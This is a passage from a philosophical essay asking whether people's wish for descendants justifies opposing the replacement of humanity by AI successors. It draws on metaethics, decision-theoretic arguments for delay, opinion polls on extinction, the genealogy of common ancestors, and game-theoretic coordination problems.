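Michael Smith, in *The Moral Problem* (1994), gives a reason to think something is wrong with Clara. "She wants to do what is right" can mean that she wants to do whatever is right, or that she wants to do particular things, such as comforting her daughter, which are in fact right. According to Smith, good people care directly about honesty, justice, and the welfare of their families and friends. Clara cares about her daughter's welfare only because morality requires her to promote it. Smith calls this a fetish. His criticism resembles Williams's complaint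 that the husband who saves his wife partly because it is permissible has one thought too many.

Smith was arguing against philosophers who think that a moral judgement by itself need not motivate anyone. When good people change their moral judgements, their motives usually change too. If you persuade me that I was wrong to support a political party, I will normally lose my inclination to vote for it. Smith thinks his opponents can explain this only by attributing to good people a desire like Clara's, which would make them fetishists.

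Ana might welcome Smith's criticism of Clara, but his theory doesn't support her voting no. He expects a good person who judges that the handover is right to start wanting it, and thinks anyone who makes that judgement but feels no inclination to act on it is irrational. Ana can avoid that irrationality by feeling some pull towards voting yes, even if she wants descendants more.

It is also unclear whether her wish is the kind of direct concern Smith admires. She wants to have descendants in 300 years, whoever they turn out to be, much as Clara wants to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be.

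Hallvard Lillehammer replied in *Smith on Moral Fetishism* (1997) that a desire like Clara's needn't be a fetish, and that direct concern isn't always better. Suppose a father is so worn out by his teenage son that he feels no affection for him for a week. If he still makes the boy's breakfast because he thinks he ought to, he seems a better father for it. A woman whose parents brought her up to despise foreigners might never ask whether her direct concerns were mistaken if she had no others, but a wish to do what is right, whatever that is, would give her a motive to find out.

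The reply works against the claim that the desire to do what is right is always a defect, but Clara has no other desire. If Ana wants to do what is right and also loves her family directly, the vote will be painful for her, and we would probably think less of her if it weren't.

### Who has to give way?

Ana also has to deal with people who want the opposite. In *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011), Enoch, who defended realism against Street's evolutionary argument, makes another argument that bears on how she may treat them. It begins with two friends who want to spend the afternoon together. One wants to play tennis and the other wants to see a film. It would be wrong for either to insist on getting her way. They should toss a coin or take turns, because neither friend's preference matters more.

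Enoch thinks that disputes about facts are different. *Enoch's Defense of Robust Meta-Ethical Realism*, by Björnsson and Francén Olinder, describes an example in which you and a partner have to defuse a bomb. You correctly believe that the red wire should be cut, but your partner thinks it is the blue one, which would set the bomb off. You shouldn't toss a coin to decide. The same seems true of a moral dispute between two researchers over how to run an experiment on animals. One method is slightly cheaper but causes the animals serious suffering, which one researcher thinks is wrong and the other thinks doesn't matter. The researcher who objects may stand her ground.

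Enoch concludes that moral disagreements are not clashes of preference, because if they were, the people involved ought to compromise, and generally they need not. He allows that you may have to give way if the disagreement itself should make you doubt your view, or if standing firm would have very bad consequences.

Enoch aimed his argument at a theory about morality, but it is also a problem for anyone who says her wish for descendants is only a preference. If Faggella also had only a preference, the dispute would be like the one about tennis, and Ana would have to accept something like a coin toss over whether humanity continues. Her position is worse, because Faggella thinks replacement would be better and, in the case we are considering, Ana agrees. He may therefore refuse the coin toss, like the person who knows which wire to cut, while she would have to accept it.

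She could propose another impartial procedure, such as giving everyone an equal vote. That might well suit her if most people want humanity to continue. But when Faggella asks why he should accept the result, she will have to say that it is fair, which is a moral claim, because her preference gives him no reason to let her side win.

### Is a mere preference always weaker?

Enoch's critics think he exaggerates the difference between preferences and moral judgements. Manne and Sobel point out in *Disagreeing about How to Disagree* that many clashes of preference put no pressure on anyone to compromise. If you have two watches and want to keep both, you don't owe me one just because I want them. If I want more stars in the sky and you like it as it is, neither of us has to become indifferent. The two friends have to compromise because they both want above all to spend the afternoon together.

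This doesn't solve Ana's problem, since the vote will settle the future for everyone. But Manne and Sobel also suggest that whether someone may stand firm depends on how important it is that she gets her way, whether or not the dispute is moral. They imagine two people who plan to spend an afternoon volunteering. One thinks it morally better to help a film society, and the other thinks it better to help teach tennis to troubled young people. They should compromise even though they disagree about morality, because not much depends on the choice. Now suppose someone wants to spend the afternoon torturing a dog, which he admits is wrong, and you would rather play tennis. You don't disagree about morality, but you certainly shouldn't decide by tossing a coin.

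In another pair of cases, Jack and Jill share their evening meals, and Jack wants to start eating shrimp. Jill refuses, in one case because she finds shrimp disgusting and in the other because she thinks eating them is wrong. Manne and Sobel think she may keep refusing in both cases, since being able to refuse a food is much more important than being able to eat anything one likes.

Ana could similarly say that it is more important for people to be able to refuse to let their kind die out than for Faggella to get the successors he hopes for. This is plausible, but it is a claim about what is important, not just a report of what she wants. Manne and Sobel count both what is important to a particular person and what is important impersonally. Ana has conceded that the impersonal stakes favour replacement, so she would have to argue that the personal stakes, for her and everyone like her, are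 high enough to make her refusal permissible.

Sinclair (2014), in *On Standing One's Ground*, considers two nations that claim an island in the river between them, which each regards as central to its identity. If there is no fact about which has the better claim, Sinclair thinks both may still refuse to toss a coin, because people needn't give up their deepest concerns just because others disagree. He means concerns that they endorse on reflection, resist losing, regard as very important, and hope others will come to share. Standing firm may also give the two sides time to find a better solution, such as joint sovereignty.

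Ana's wish for humanity to survive could easily meet these conditions. Her wish for her own line to continue fits less well, since she can hardly hope that Ben will come to care about it as she does. But Sinclair's permission extends to both nations, and would extend to Faggella if he cared as much as Ana does. It would let Ana refuse to give way, but would give her no grounds for claiming that Faggella should. Like Enoch, Sinclair is discussing cases in which standing firm has no seriously bad consequences, and successionists would say that no consequence is worse than losing a much better future.

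Björnsson and Francén Olinder explain Enoch's examples differently. They suggest that judging an act to be right means judging that it takes proper account of everyone's interests and preferences. The researcher who objects to the painful experiment has already considered what her colleague wants and what the animals would suffer, while someone who insists on tennis because she likes it hasn't considered anyone else. This explanation doesn't require moral truths that are independent of our attitudes, so Ana can't escape the problem by becoming an anti-realist. Her position is weaker because "I want descendants" takes no account of anyone who wants something different.

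Ana could escape Enoch's argument by denying that there are any moral truths. Faraci (2012), in *David Enoch, Taking Morality Seriously*, notes that the argument depends on a moral premise, which someone who held this view would reject. On that view, Ana wouldn't be wrong to insist on getting her way, but neither would Faggella.

Still, her wish differs from a preference for tennis in one respect. Enoch, in *Why I am an Objectivist about Ethics (And Why You Are, Too)*, borrows a joke from Korsgaard about a child who is glad that he hates spinach, because if he liked it he would eat it, and it's yucky. The joke works because the child's only reason not to eat spinach is that he dislikes it. It wouldn't be funny if a man said he was glad not to have grown up in the eighteenth century because he would have accepted slavery. Enoch takes this as a sign that we regard the wrongness of slavery as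 independent of our attitudes.

Ana might say she is glad that she wants humanity to survive, because otherwise she might have voted to end it. Although she calls her wish a preference, the remark isn't funny, because she wants there to be people even in a situation where she has stopped caring. The friends want to enjoy their afternoon, so whoever is disappointed today can make up for it by choosing next week. Nobody could make it up to Ana in that way if humanity ended. That is some reason not to settle the matter by tossing a coin, but it doesn't show that she should get her way.

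### Waiting to find out

So far Ana has been convinced that replacement would be better, but people who are convinced of something can be wrong. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that replacement would be better than humanity's continuing, by 10 units of value, and a 40 per cent chance that it would be worse by 10. The expected value of replacing humanity now, compared with never doing so, is

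0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

If people instead wait until they know, they will go ahead only if replacement is better. The expected value of waiting is

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

minus whatever the delay costs. So waiting is better as long as the delay costs less than 4, even though replacement is more likely than not to be an improvement. Waiting has this value because people can still choose replacement later, whereas nobody can bring humanity back once it is gone (or so we may assume).

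In practice they might never be certain. If an inquiry would reach the right answer 80 per cent of the time, whichever answer is right, waiting for it would be worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 10, or 4, minus the cost of delay. If it would be right only 60 per cent of the time, waiting would be worth at most 2, which is no better than acting now. Someone who thinks evolution has distorted all our values, including those we would use in the inquiry, may doubt that waiting would teach us much.

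In a related argument, one of Panickssery's readers wrote that anyone who says people ought to sacrifice their own children's future for an abstract greater good has an overwhelming burden to show that this isn't a mistake. The reader doubted that utilitarian theories were precise enough, or widely enough accepted, to meet that burden.

As a general rule about sacrifices, this is too convenient. A factory owner could use it to demand overwhelming proof before he stopped poisoning a river. But the calculation supports a narrower version. Let p be the probability that replacement would be better, G the gain if it is, L the loss if it isn't, and c the cost of waiting for a reliable answer. Replacing humanity now is worth pG − (1 − p)L, and waiting is worth pG − c. So it is better to act now only if

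c > (1 − p)L

If L is 10 and the harm from delay is 0.1, successionists would have to be more than 99 per cent confident for acting now to make sense. The size of the gain G doesn't affect this threshold, because people who wait can still have it. Faggella therefore can't meet the burden by describing greater bliss unless he shows that delay would forfeit a significant part of it.

Another of Panickssery's readers estimated that about one galaxy a year moves permanently out of our reach. If civilisation could eventually affect 20 billion galaxies, as Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate, a century's delay would lose about one in 200 million of them. The expected loss from delay would be much greater if humanity might destroy itself before building any successor, or if careless people might build a bad one first.

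On this version, the burden falls on anyone who proposes something irreversible, whoever makes the sacrifice. It would fall on Ana if she wanted to make artificial successors impossible for ever. It also doesn't depend on her partiality to her own family, so Clara, who wants only to do what is right, should vote no for now too. If a reliable answer in favour of replacement eventually comes, Clara will vote yes the next time, and Ana will have to decide whether she still wants to vote no.

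## How many people want humanity to continue

Ana's chances of winning the vote depend on how many other people want what she wants. The fourth step of the argument is that most people do, but Panickssery offers this only as a guess. Psychologists and pollsters have gathered relevant evidence, though they have more often asked whether extinction would be bad, or how much people fear it, than whether people want humanity to continue.

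### The first 80 per cent and the last 20

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad, and 78 per cent said that it would. When asked how strongly they felt that it needed to be prevented, they averaged 6.0 on a scale from 1 to 7. They were much less sure that the world becomes better when a happy person comes into existence (4.5, where 4 is the midpoint), so probably few of them were reasoning like total utilitarians.

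The researchers then adapted a thought experiment of Parfit's for 1,251 British participants. One group compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80 per cent of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Most people ranked them in that order, and the researchers asked those people whether losing the first 80 per cent or the last 20 per cent made the greater difference "in terms of badness". Someone who thinks extinction is bad because of the deaths should choose the first 80 per cent, while someone who thinks it is bad mainly because humanity loses its future should choose the last 20, because people could recover from the smaller catastrophe. Only 23 per cent chose the last 20.

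Other groups answered altered versions of the question. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, nobody died, but 80 or 100 per cent of people became unable to have children. A third version reminded participants to consider the long-term consequences, and a fourth described a wonderful future for humanity if anyone survived. Schubert and colleagues repeated the experiment with 855 Americans.

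| Version | British participants who chose the last 20 per cent | American participants who chose the last 20 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| People die | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die | 44% | 35% |
| People become infertile | 47% | 29% |
| People die, with a reminder about the long term | 50% | 39% |
| People die, but any survivors recover and humanity has a wonderful future | 77% | 67% |

The infertility version comes closest to Ana's wish, but its result is hard to interpret. If she cares only about her own line and doesn't know whether she would be among the infertile, the smaller catastrophe gives her an 80 per cent chance of having no further descendants. The larger one raises that chance by only 20 percentage points. She should think the first 80 per cent makes the greater difference, while someone who cares only about the species should choose the last 20.

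Most participants in both countries gave the answer that fits concern for one's own family line, and didn't regard the end of the species as the larger part of the loss. They may have been thinking of their own families, or they may just have pitied billions of people who couldn't have children. In the American sample, the difference between the infertility version and the original fell just short of statistical significance.

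The description of a wonderful future made the most difference. Participants read that life would be "better than today in every conceivable way", without wars, crime or depression. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people care how good the future would be, since the simple reminder had a smaller effect. They are probably right, but the description also said that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, which the reminder did not mention. A successionist would want to know which detail changed people's minds, because people who care about happiness might be consoled by happy machines, whereas people who care about human culture would also ask whether the machines would preserve it.

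### Bad, good or neither

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked 185 Americans in 2022, 143 Chinese participants in 2023 and another 251 Americans in 2024 whether human extinction would be good or bad. In 2024 they asked whether it would be "good or bad if humanity went extinct" in the next 100 years, and explained that this meant "no human being will ever live anymore".

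| Sample | Bad | Neither | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2022 | 68.6% | 24.9% | 6.5% |
| China, 2023 | 69.9% | 21.0% | 9.1% |
| United States, 2024 | 66.1% | 27.1% | 6.8% |

These samples were small and came from online panels, so they give only a rough idea of what Americans think and an even rougher idea of what Chinese people think. Still, about two thirds of each sample called extinction bad, and fewer than one in ten called it good.

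The answers also depend on the response options. In the 2024 sample, 66 per cent called extinction bad, but 74 per cent rated it above the midpoint of a scale from "not bad at all" to "extremely bad". At least 7 per cent must therefore have declined to call it bad and then rated it above the midpoint.

Calling something bad is different from not wanting it. Ana could say that humanity's end would be neither good nor bad and still want her line to continue, so the people who answered "neither" may include some of her allies. The reasons Coleman and colleagues' participants endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations and the pain of those who died. Unlike Ana, then, her allies may think that morality supports what they want. This barely weakens the fourth step, because people who think extinction would be a moral disaster usually want to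 prevent it too.

More importantly, most participants assumed a catastrophe that killed everyone with a great deal of suffering. On average they still considered painless extinction bad, though less so, but they weren't comparing it with a planet full of admirable machines. If 66 per cent call extinction bad, but a quarter of those would accept it for the sake of a worthy successor, just under half of all participants remain opposed.

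### Fear of extinction

Pollsters have asked many Americans how dangerous they think AI is. YouGov questioned 1,000 adult citizens in April 2023, and *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports another survey from that year. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the university's own national survey. ABC News, the Washington Post and the polling company Ipsos ran another, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

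| Source | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | How concerned are you that future AI systems could threaten human survival? | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, 2023 | Do you agree that "AI is likely to cause human extinction"? | 48% agreed |
| YouGov, April 2023 | How concerned are you that AI will cause "the end of the human race on Earth"? | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
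| The Pulse of NH, October 2026 | How great is the risk of human extinction from the growth of AI? | 33% said high |
| Jain, May–June 2026 | Is humanity likely to go extinct because of AI? | 27% said likely |

The 73 per cent and 33 per cent figures come from polls published within weeks of each other. They needn't conflict, since someone can worry that AI could threaten human survival without thinking the risk is high. Naming a cause also seems to make people more worried. YouGov found that 43 per cent were concerned about the human race ending, but 66 per cent were concerned about nuclear weapons ending it.

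YouGov's figures on concern about human extinction don't show how many people want humanity to survive, because concern depends both on how much people would mind an outcome and on how likely they think it is. Only 31 per cent said they were concerned about a global inability to have children ending the human race, perhaps because few expected it. Among people over 65, who are the most likely to have grandchildren, 29 per cent were concerned about humanity's end, compared with 62 per cent of people under 30. The older group were also less likely to expect it within ten years, though YouGov notes that the age gap was wider for concern than for expectation.

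### Would people accept a successor?

Questions about hopeful futures come closer to what Faggella proposes. In *Building an unpopular world*, Teslo (2026) reports that the firm Blue Rose Research asked just over 2,000 American adults about futures that AI companies describe as success. Of the respondents, 59 per cent rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI, 67 per cent had a negative view of an AI-run future, and 68 per cent wanted humans to make all major decisions. Teslo concludes that Americans reject AI "gone right" as well as AI gone wrong.

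These answers are about who should be in charge, and a world run by AI could still have billions of people in it. Most people who object to living under machines would presumably also object to humanity dying out and leaving the world to them, but a few might not. Someone could hate being governed by an AI and still be content for machines to replace humanity after the last free human had died of old age.

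People's answers about artificial minds also depend heavily on the scenario they are given. Noble Predictive Insights polled 2,585 people for a news service in June. The Center Square's *Poll* (2026) reports that 77 per cent of registered voters thought AI should always be treated as a tool under human control, and 11 per cent thought advanced systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood. But when *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* asked what humanity should do if a language model developed the capacity to suffer, 68 per cent agreed that we must avoid causing it unnecessary suffering, and 50 per cent that we must respect its personhood.

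Faggella asks people to suppose that the machines are conscious, admirable and happier than we can imagine. We can't predict how people would respond to that from their opinions of the AI they know. A fair survey would describe such machines, say that the last people would live out comfortable lives, and ask whether this would be an acceptable end for humanity. It might also ask half the sample about "humanity" and the other half about "your own descendants", since the two wordings could easily get different answers.

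I think most Americans would probably say no. About two thirds of people in the American samples called extinction bad, and a majority of Blue Rose's respondents didn't want to live under AI even when it went well. This evidence is indirect, though, and mostly comes from one country.

### Agreeing on what to avoid

In the discussion of Panickssery's post, one reader guessed that preferences about what should come after present-day humans vary so much that no possible outcome would appeal to more than half the population. Some people want a future they would recognise, while others find that unrealistic or unappealing and care about how humanity is replaced, or about which of its qualities survive. Someone replied that most people very probably don't want AI to replace humanity in the foreseeable future, so preferences can't vary that much.

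Most people could oppose a machine takeover without agreeing on the future they want. Suppose that 30 per cent of people want human beings to stay as they are, 30 per cent want them to enhance themselves, 30 per cent want them to share the world with artificial minds, and 10 per cent want machines to take over. If each group finds only its own future desirable, 90 per cent oppose the takeover and no future appeals to more than 30 per cent.

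The Quinnipiac University Poll offered respondents four options for the pace of AI development. 47 per cent wanted companies to slow down, and 30 per cent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated. Together these groups made up 77 per cent, but neither option had a majority. Opinion is also divided on whether to create AI at all. In a survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 49.5 per cent of Americans disagreed that creating AI would be wrong whatever its benefits.

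Even when each of several views has a large majority, most people may not hold all of them. In Blue Rose's poll, 65 per cent opposed a world without work, 68 per cent wanted humans to make all major decisions and 72 per cent opposed legal rights for AI. The share who held all three views could be as high as 65 per cent or as low as 5 per cent (65 + 68 + 72 − 200). It is probably nearer the top of that range, because people who dislike one of these changes are likely to dislike the others, but the exact share can't be calculated from the separate percentages.

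The plausibility of the reader's guess depends on what counts as desirable. Most people could probably accept a great many futures if an outcome only has to be better than extinction. But if it has to be close to what people would choose for themselves, perhaps no future would satisfy half of them.

Another participant thought that varied preferences needn't cause much conflict, because different things can happen to different people in the same world. For example, families who want unenhanced children could live in one place and families who want enhanced children in another. The first reader answered that nobody can settle the question of what should replace humanity by dividing people into separate communities.

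A further reply gave examples of conflicts that separation wouldn't solve. Bob wants to protect the Earth's ecosystems, and Bill wants to end them because wild animals suffer there. Giving Bill his own planet doesn't help, since the animals on Bob's planet still suffer. In another example, a strict religious community wants to make sure its children never leave the faith. If outsiders respect its autonomy, the children who would have been happier elsewhere suffer, but if outsiders insist on teaching the children about other ways to live, their parents live in fear of losing them. More wealth might make such conflicts worse, for example by letting people create more of the artificial minds that others think they are mistreating.

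These examples show that some preferences can't all be satisfied, however much there is to share, but not how many people have such preferences. The person who gave the examples offered no figures for the "significant fraction" they mentioned. Preferences about humanity's survival clearly conflict in this way. If the 7 to 9 per cent who told Coleman and colleagues that extinction would be good really want it, no division of territory could satisfy both them and Ana.

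### What people would give up

Most people may want humanity to continue, but not very strongly. The median American in Coleman and colleagues' 2022 sample thought the world should spend 11 per cent of its income on reducing the risk of extinction, and guessed it was spending 2 per cent. But the question was about the world's money, so a generous answer cost respondents nothing. When the 2024 sample ranked eight issues by importance, extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transport and car crashes.

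In the 2022 sample, 63 per cent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's highest priority. Yet 71 per cent gave answers implying that extinction wasn't likely enough to justify this. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5 per cent, while the median chance they thought would justify making it the top priority was 30 per cent. At least 34 per cent must have given both of these contradictory answers.

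Jain found something similar among voters. A quarter of them thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but didn't name AI as one of their two most important issues. They may still care about extinction but feel powerless to prevent it, and so sensibly give more thought to problems like paying rent. Coleman and colleagues' participants thought governments could do a lot to reduce the risk of extinction, but rated what a typical citizen could do at only 3 out of 7.

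People's answers might also change if they thought more carefully. Schubert and colleagues found that a short reminder about the long term more than doubled the share of participants who thought the last 20 per cent made the greater difference. Participants who did better on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers were also more likely to think so. These results suggest that reflection would make people mind extinction more, but the test result comes from comparing different people, so it doesn't show that thinking harder changed anyone's mind.

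Coleman and colleagues had less success in changing people's priorities. They asked half of 1,000 Americans how likely the death of a whole city would have to be before preventing it became society's top priority, then asked everyone the same question about the whole world. The median answer for the world was 9.5 per cent among those who had considered the city first, and 20 per cent among the rest. But the two groups gave almost the same priority to preventing extinction when they compared it with issues such as healthcare and education. In another experiment, a 10-to-15-minute lesson on multiplying the probability of a disaster by its size did not change people's priorities.

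Idealised preferences would require far more than a quarter of an hour of reflection. People who have thought about extinction for years seem to mind it more. Schubert and colleagues put the original question to people who regarded reducing existential risk as their most important cause, and 86 per cent of those who ranked the outcomes in the usual order said that losing the last 20 per cent was worse. But many of them may have taken up the cause because they already thought so.

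## Cooperating to prevent human extinction on the basis of shared preferences

The fifth step of the argument from wanting descendants was that people who want humanity to continue can act together to help it do so, though they may not manage this even if most people want it. Panickssery expects other people to want the species to exist, as she does, and to want everyone to have the right to prefer their own families. She doesn't expect them to prefer her family to their own.

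Ana and Ben want different descendants, but neither can have them unless humanity survives. Over a long enough period, their two wishes also come to be about nearly the same people.

### How two family lines become one

Everyone has two parents, four grandparents and eight great-grandparents. Thirty-three generations back, a family tree has about 8.6 billion places. The world's population was smaller than that at the time, so the same people must fill many of the places, and different people's trees must overlap.

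Chang (1999), in *Recent common ancestors of all present-day individuals*, worked out how quickly this happens in a simple model where the population stays the same size and each person's two parents are drawn at random from the previous generation. In a large population of n people, everyone's most recent common ancestor lived about log₂(n) generations ago. Anyone who lived at least about 1.77 × log₂(n) generations ago and has living descendants is an ancestor of everyone alive. For 8 billion people, log₂(n) is 32.9, so that second point is about 58 generations ago, or roughly 1,750 years if a generation lasts thirty years.

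We can run the same process forwards. If a fraction x of one generation descends from Ana, someone in the next generation lacks her as an ancestor only if neither parent descends from her. The fraction y of the next generation who do descend from her is therefore, on average,

y = 1 − (1 − x)²

While x is small, this nearly doubles it. If Ana starts as one person in 8 billion, her descendants would make up about two thirds of the population after 33 generations and nearly all of it after 38. The 58 generations allow for lines that by chance stay tiny for centuries before they spread. Alexander (2026), in *Specieslike clusters based on identical ancestor points*, compares the process to an unfair contest between two teams. A child of one descendant and one non-descendant always joins Ana's team.

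Ana's line can still die out early. In Chang's model, about 80 per cent of people eventually become ancestors of everyone, and the other 20 per cent become ancestors of no one (Gravel and Steel, 2014, *The existence and abundance of ghost ancestors in biparental populations*). If Ana has only one child, the chance that her line dies out is also about 20 per cent. With two children it is about 4 per cent, because both of their lines would have to die out. Ana therefore has a good chance of getting what she wants if humanity survives, though no guarantee, and she has no chance if it goes extinct.

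People don't choose partners at random from the whole world, so Rohde, Olson and Chang (2004), in *Modelling the recent common ancestry of all living humans*, added people's tendency to have children within their own social group and the relative isolation of distant populations. In *Research on Ancestry*, Olson explains why this delays the merging of ancestries less than one might expect. Each migrant brings a whole family tree along, so a few migrants between loosely connected groups are enough to make them behave almost like one group. He says that everyone's most recent common ancestor probably lived in the first millennium BC, and that a few thousand years earlier every person was an ancestor of either everyone alive today or no one alive today.

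Hawks reports in *When did humankind's last common ancestor live?* that allowing for separate populations moved the estimated date of the common ancestor from about 1,000 years ago to between 3,000 and 4,000 years ago. Alexander places the point at which each person was an ancestor of either everyone alive today or no one alive today within the past ten thousand years. Ana's line might therefore need several thousand years to merge with everyone else's. This could happen faster than in the past, because people now travel and marry across continents far more than they did for most of history.

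Lines of descent can merge even when groups treat one another badly. Hawks considers Tasmania the best candidate for long isolation, since rising seas cut it off about 12,000 years ago. After British colonists settled there in 1803, most of its Aboriginal people died of disease or were murdered. Within a century, all their living descendants also had British or other ancestors. Someone who wants her line to continue presumably hopes for more than just having descendants.

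### Descent without resemblance

Ana may want her descendants to inherit something from her, such as her mother's crooked teeth, but her distant descendants may inherit none of her DNA. A parent passes on DNA in a limited number of blocks, while the number of a person's ancestral lines doubles with each generation back. For a genome of roughly human length, Gravel and Steel's formula gives about 750 blocks after twenty generations, spread over more than a million lines, so most lines contribute no DNA. *Counting the genetic ancestors from source populations* quotes the remark that someone descended from Shakespeare by a single line probably shares no genes with him.

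Matsen and Evans (2008) show in *To what extent does genealogical ancestry imply genetic ancestry?* that people with more descendants leave more copies of their genes on average, but that the most recent common ancestor of a whole population may leave none. In Gravel and Steel's simulations of large populations, about 0.5 per cent of individuals were ancestors of everyone 100 generations later but had passed on none of their genes.

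If Ana wants genealogical descendants in the year 4000, she and Ben probably want the same people to exist. If she wants people who resemble her, the genealogy makes it unlikely that she will get them and gives her no reason to think that she and Ben will want the same people. Cultural resemblance might last longer, since a song can pass to someone who isn't a relative.

Ana's family tree gives her another reason to care about strangers. A descendant ten generations from now will have 1,024 places for ancestors in Ana's generation, and Ana may fill only one of them. Other people, most of whom she will never meet, fill the rest. If she wants that descendant to exist, she needs those people to have surviving children too.

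But most of this merging happens slowly. People are probably moved more by fear for their grandchildren than by concern for people in the year 4000, and in the next century Ana's and Ben's family lines will still be separate. When Ana and Ben compete for the same house or place of safety, it won't help to tell them that their descendants will be the same people in two thousand years.

### Why people who want the same thing may not act

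Suppose that a million people each value humanity's survival at 10 million units, and that a contribution costs 1 unit and raises the chance of survival by one in a billion. If Ana contributes, the benefit to her is

10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000,000 = 0.01

which is less than the contribution costs her. But the other 999,999 people benefit by the same amount, so the total benefit is 10,000. If everyone contributes, the chance of survival rises by one in a thousand, and each person gets a benefit worth 10,000 for a cost of 1. If each considers only what her own contribution does for her, nobody contributes.

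Economists call survival a public good in such a case, because people who don't contribute to it benefit as much as those who do. Ana would have to value survival at over a billion units, a hundred times as much as she does, before contributing was worthwhile for her sake alone.

It also doesn't help if Ana and Ben both want humanity to survive for its own sake and don't mind whose descendants live. Each would still like to keep their own savings, so they disagree about who should pay.

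A little concern for other people would be enough to make contributing worthwhile for Ana. Her contribution gives everyone else a combined benefit of about 10,000. If she thinks satisfying a stranger's wish is one ten-thousandth as important as satisfying her own, that benefit adds about 1 to the value she places on contributing, which is enough to change her decision. This is far less concern for others than utilitarianism demands, but more than she would have if she only wanted descendants of her own.

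### When each will act if the others do

Some joint projects are easier because people *want* to do their part as long as others do theirs. Imagine two companies developing dangerous AI. Their directors have children, and would rather stop than win a race that might kill everyone. The invented figures below show how good each result is for the first company's directors.

| The first company | The other company stops | The other company continues |
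|---|---|---|
| Stops | 10 | 0 |
| Continues | 7 | 4 |

If the other company stops, the first does better by stopping too. If the other continues, the first would rather continue than fall behind for nothing. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each side needs only to be sure enough of the other. If p is the chance that the other company will stop, stopping is better when

10p > 7p + 4(1 − p)

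which means that p must be above 4/7, or about 57 per cent.

Cooperation becomes harder with more companies. Suppose a company has ten rivals, and stopping is worthwhile only if they all stop. If each rival has an independent 95 per cent chance of stopping, the chance that all ten will is about 60 per cent, and the first company should stop. At 94 per cent each, the chance falls to about 54 per cent, and the first company should continue. A small loss of trust in each of the others can therefore end the arrangement, even though every director prefers that everyone stop.

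If we change the 7 in the table to 12, the companies have a different problem. Each now does better by continuing, no matter what the other does. Reassurance no longer helps, because even a director who is sure the other company will stop gets 12 by continuing and only 10 by stopping. Whether real companies face the first problem or the second depends partly on how dangerous their directors think the technology is.

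An ordinary citizen deciding whether to give money or time is usually closer to the public-goods case. Even if a million others contribute, her own contribution still brings her almost no benefit. So a signal that others will contribute would not be enough to make everyone contribute.

### Parfit's parents

Cooperation can fail even when nobody is selfish. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit describes two parents who can't communicate. Each can either give their own child some benefit or give the other's child a greater one. Say that the parents are Ana and Ben, and that the smaller benefit is worth 3 and the greater one 5. Whatever Ben does, Ana's daughter gets 3 more if Ana helps her, and the same is true of Ben and his son. But if both parents put their own children first, each child gets 3 instead of the 5 they would have got if both had helped the other's child.

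In a version closer to our subject, each parent can spend their savings in one of two ways. A shelter adds 3 percentage points to the parent's own line's chance of survival. A contribution to a shared defence against pandemics adds 2 points for each line. If both parents build shelters, each line gains 3 points, but if both contribute to the defence, each gains 4. Ana's line still does better if she builds a shelter, whatever Ben decides, and the same is true for Ben's. Two parents who each do what is best for their own line can therefore leave both lines less safe than if they had both contributed to the defence.

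Parfit calls a theory directly collectively self-defeating if everyone does worse by the theory's own standard when all follow it successfully than when nobody does. This can happen only when a theory gives different people different aims, as ordinary morality does when it tells each parent to put their own child first. If two such parents instead shared the aim of doing what was best for both children, each would help the other's child, and both children would do better.

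He concluded that ordinary morality should be revised so that parents, in such cases, ought to do what would be best for all their children. But he didn't think the same problem refuted the theory that each person should pursue their own interests. A morality is supposed to guide everyone together, so it is flawed if it makes everyone fail. Advice to an individual about her own interests isn't meant to guide everyone, so it may still be correct about what she should do given how the others behave.

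The argument from wanting descendants belongs with the advice to individuals, because Ana makes no moral claim. Parfit's dilemma shows that people with wishes like hers need some way to change the choice they face. It doesn't show that she is wrong to want her own line to continue, or even to build the shelter.

### Pledges, declarations and treaties

Two parents who can talk to each other can each promise to help the other's children if the other promises the same. A larger group can use a pledge that takes effect only when enough people have signed.

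Suppose the million people in the earlier example draw up a pledge that binds them only if at least 900,000 sign, so that nobody risks being one of a few people who pay for nothing. If exactly 899,999 others sign, Ana's signature brings the pledge into force, and she receives a benefit of 9,000 for a cost of 1. If more sign, the pledge takes effect without her, and signing leaves her 0.99 worse off. Signing is therefore worthwhile unless she thinks the second possibility is over 9,000 times as likely as the first. With a million people it may well be, so people may still be tempted to let others pay.

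The group could require every one of the million to sign. Nobody could then refuse in the hope that the others would manage without them, but a single refusal would void the pledge. This might work for ten companies but would never work for a whole population.

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares, who campaign against advanced AI, invited people to pledge to march in Washington if 100,000 people made the same pledge. A conditional pledge suits an assurance game because someone who would feel foolish marching with thirty others can safely sign it. But a march doesn't itself stop a company from training a model, and at most it persuades politicians to act.

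In October of the same year, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with dangers from powerful technologies, published its Statement on Superintelligence. The statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. The signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the political strategist Steve Bannon, who presumably disagrees with them about most other things. The statement mentioned human extinction alongside other dangers, such as the loss of freedom and economic security, so people could sign without sharing one another's reasons.

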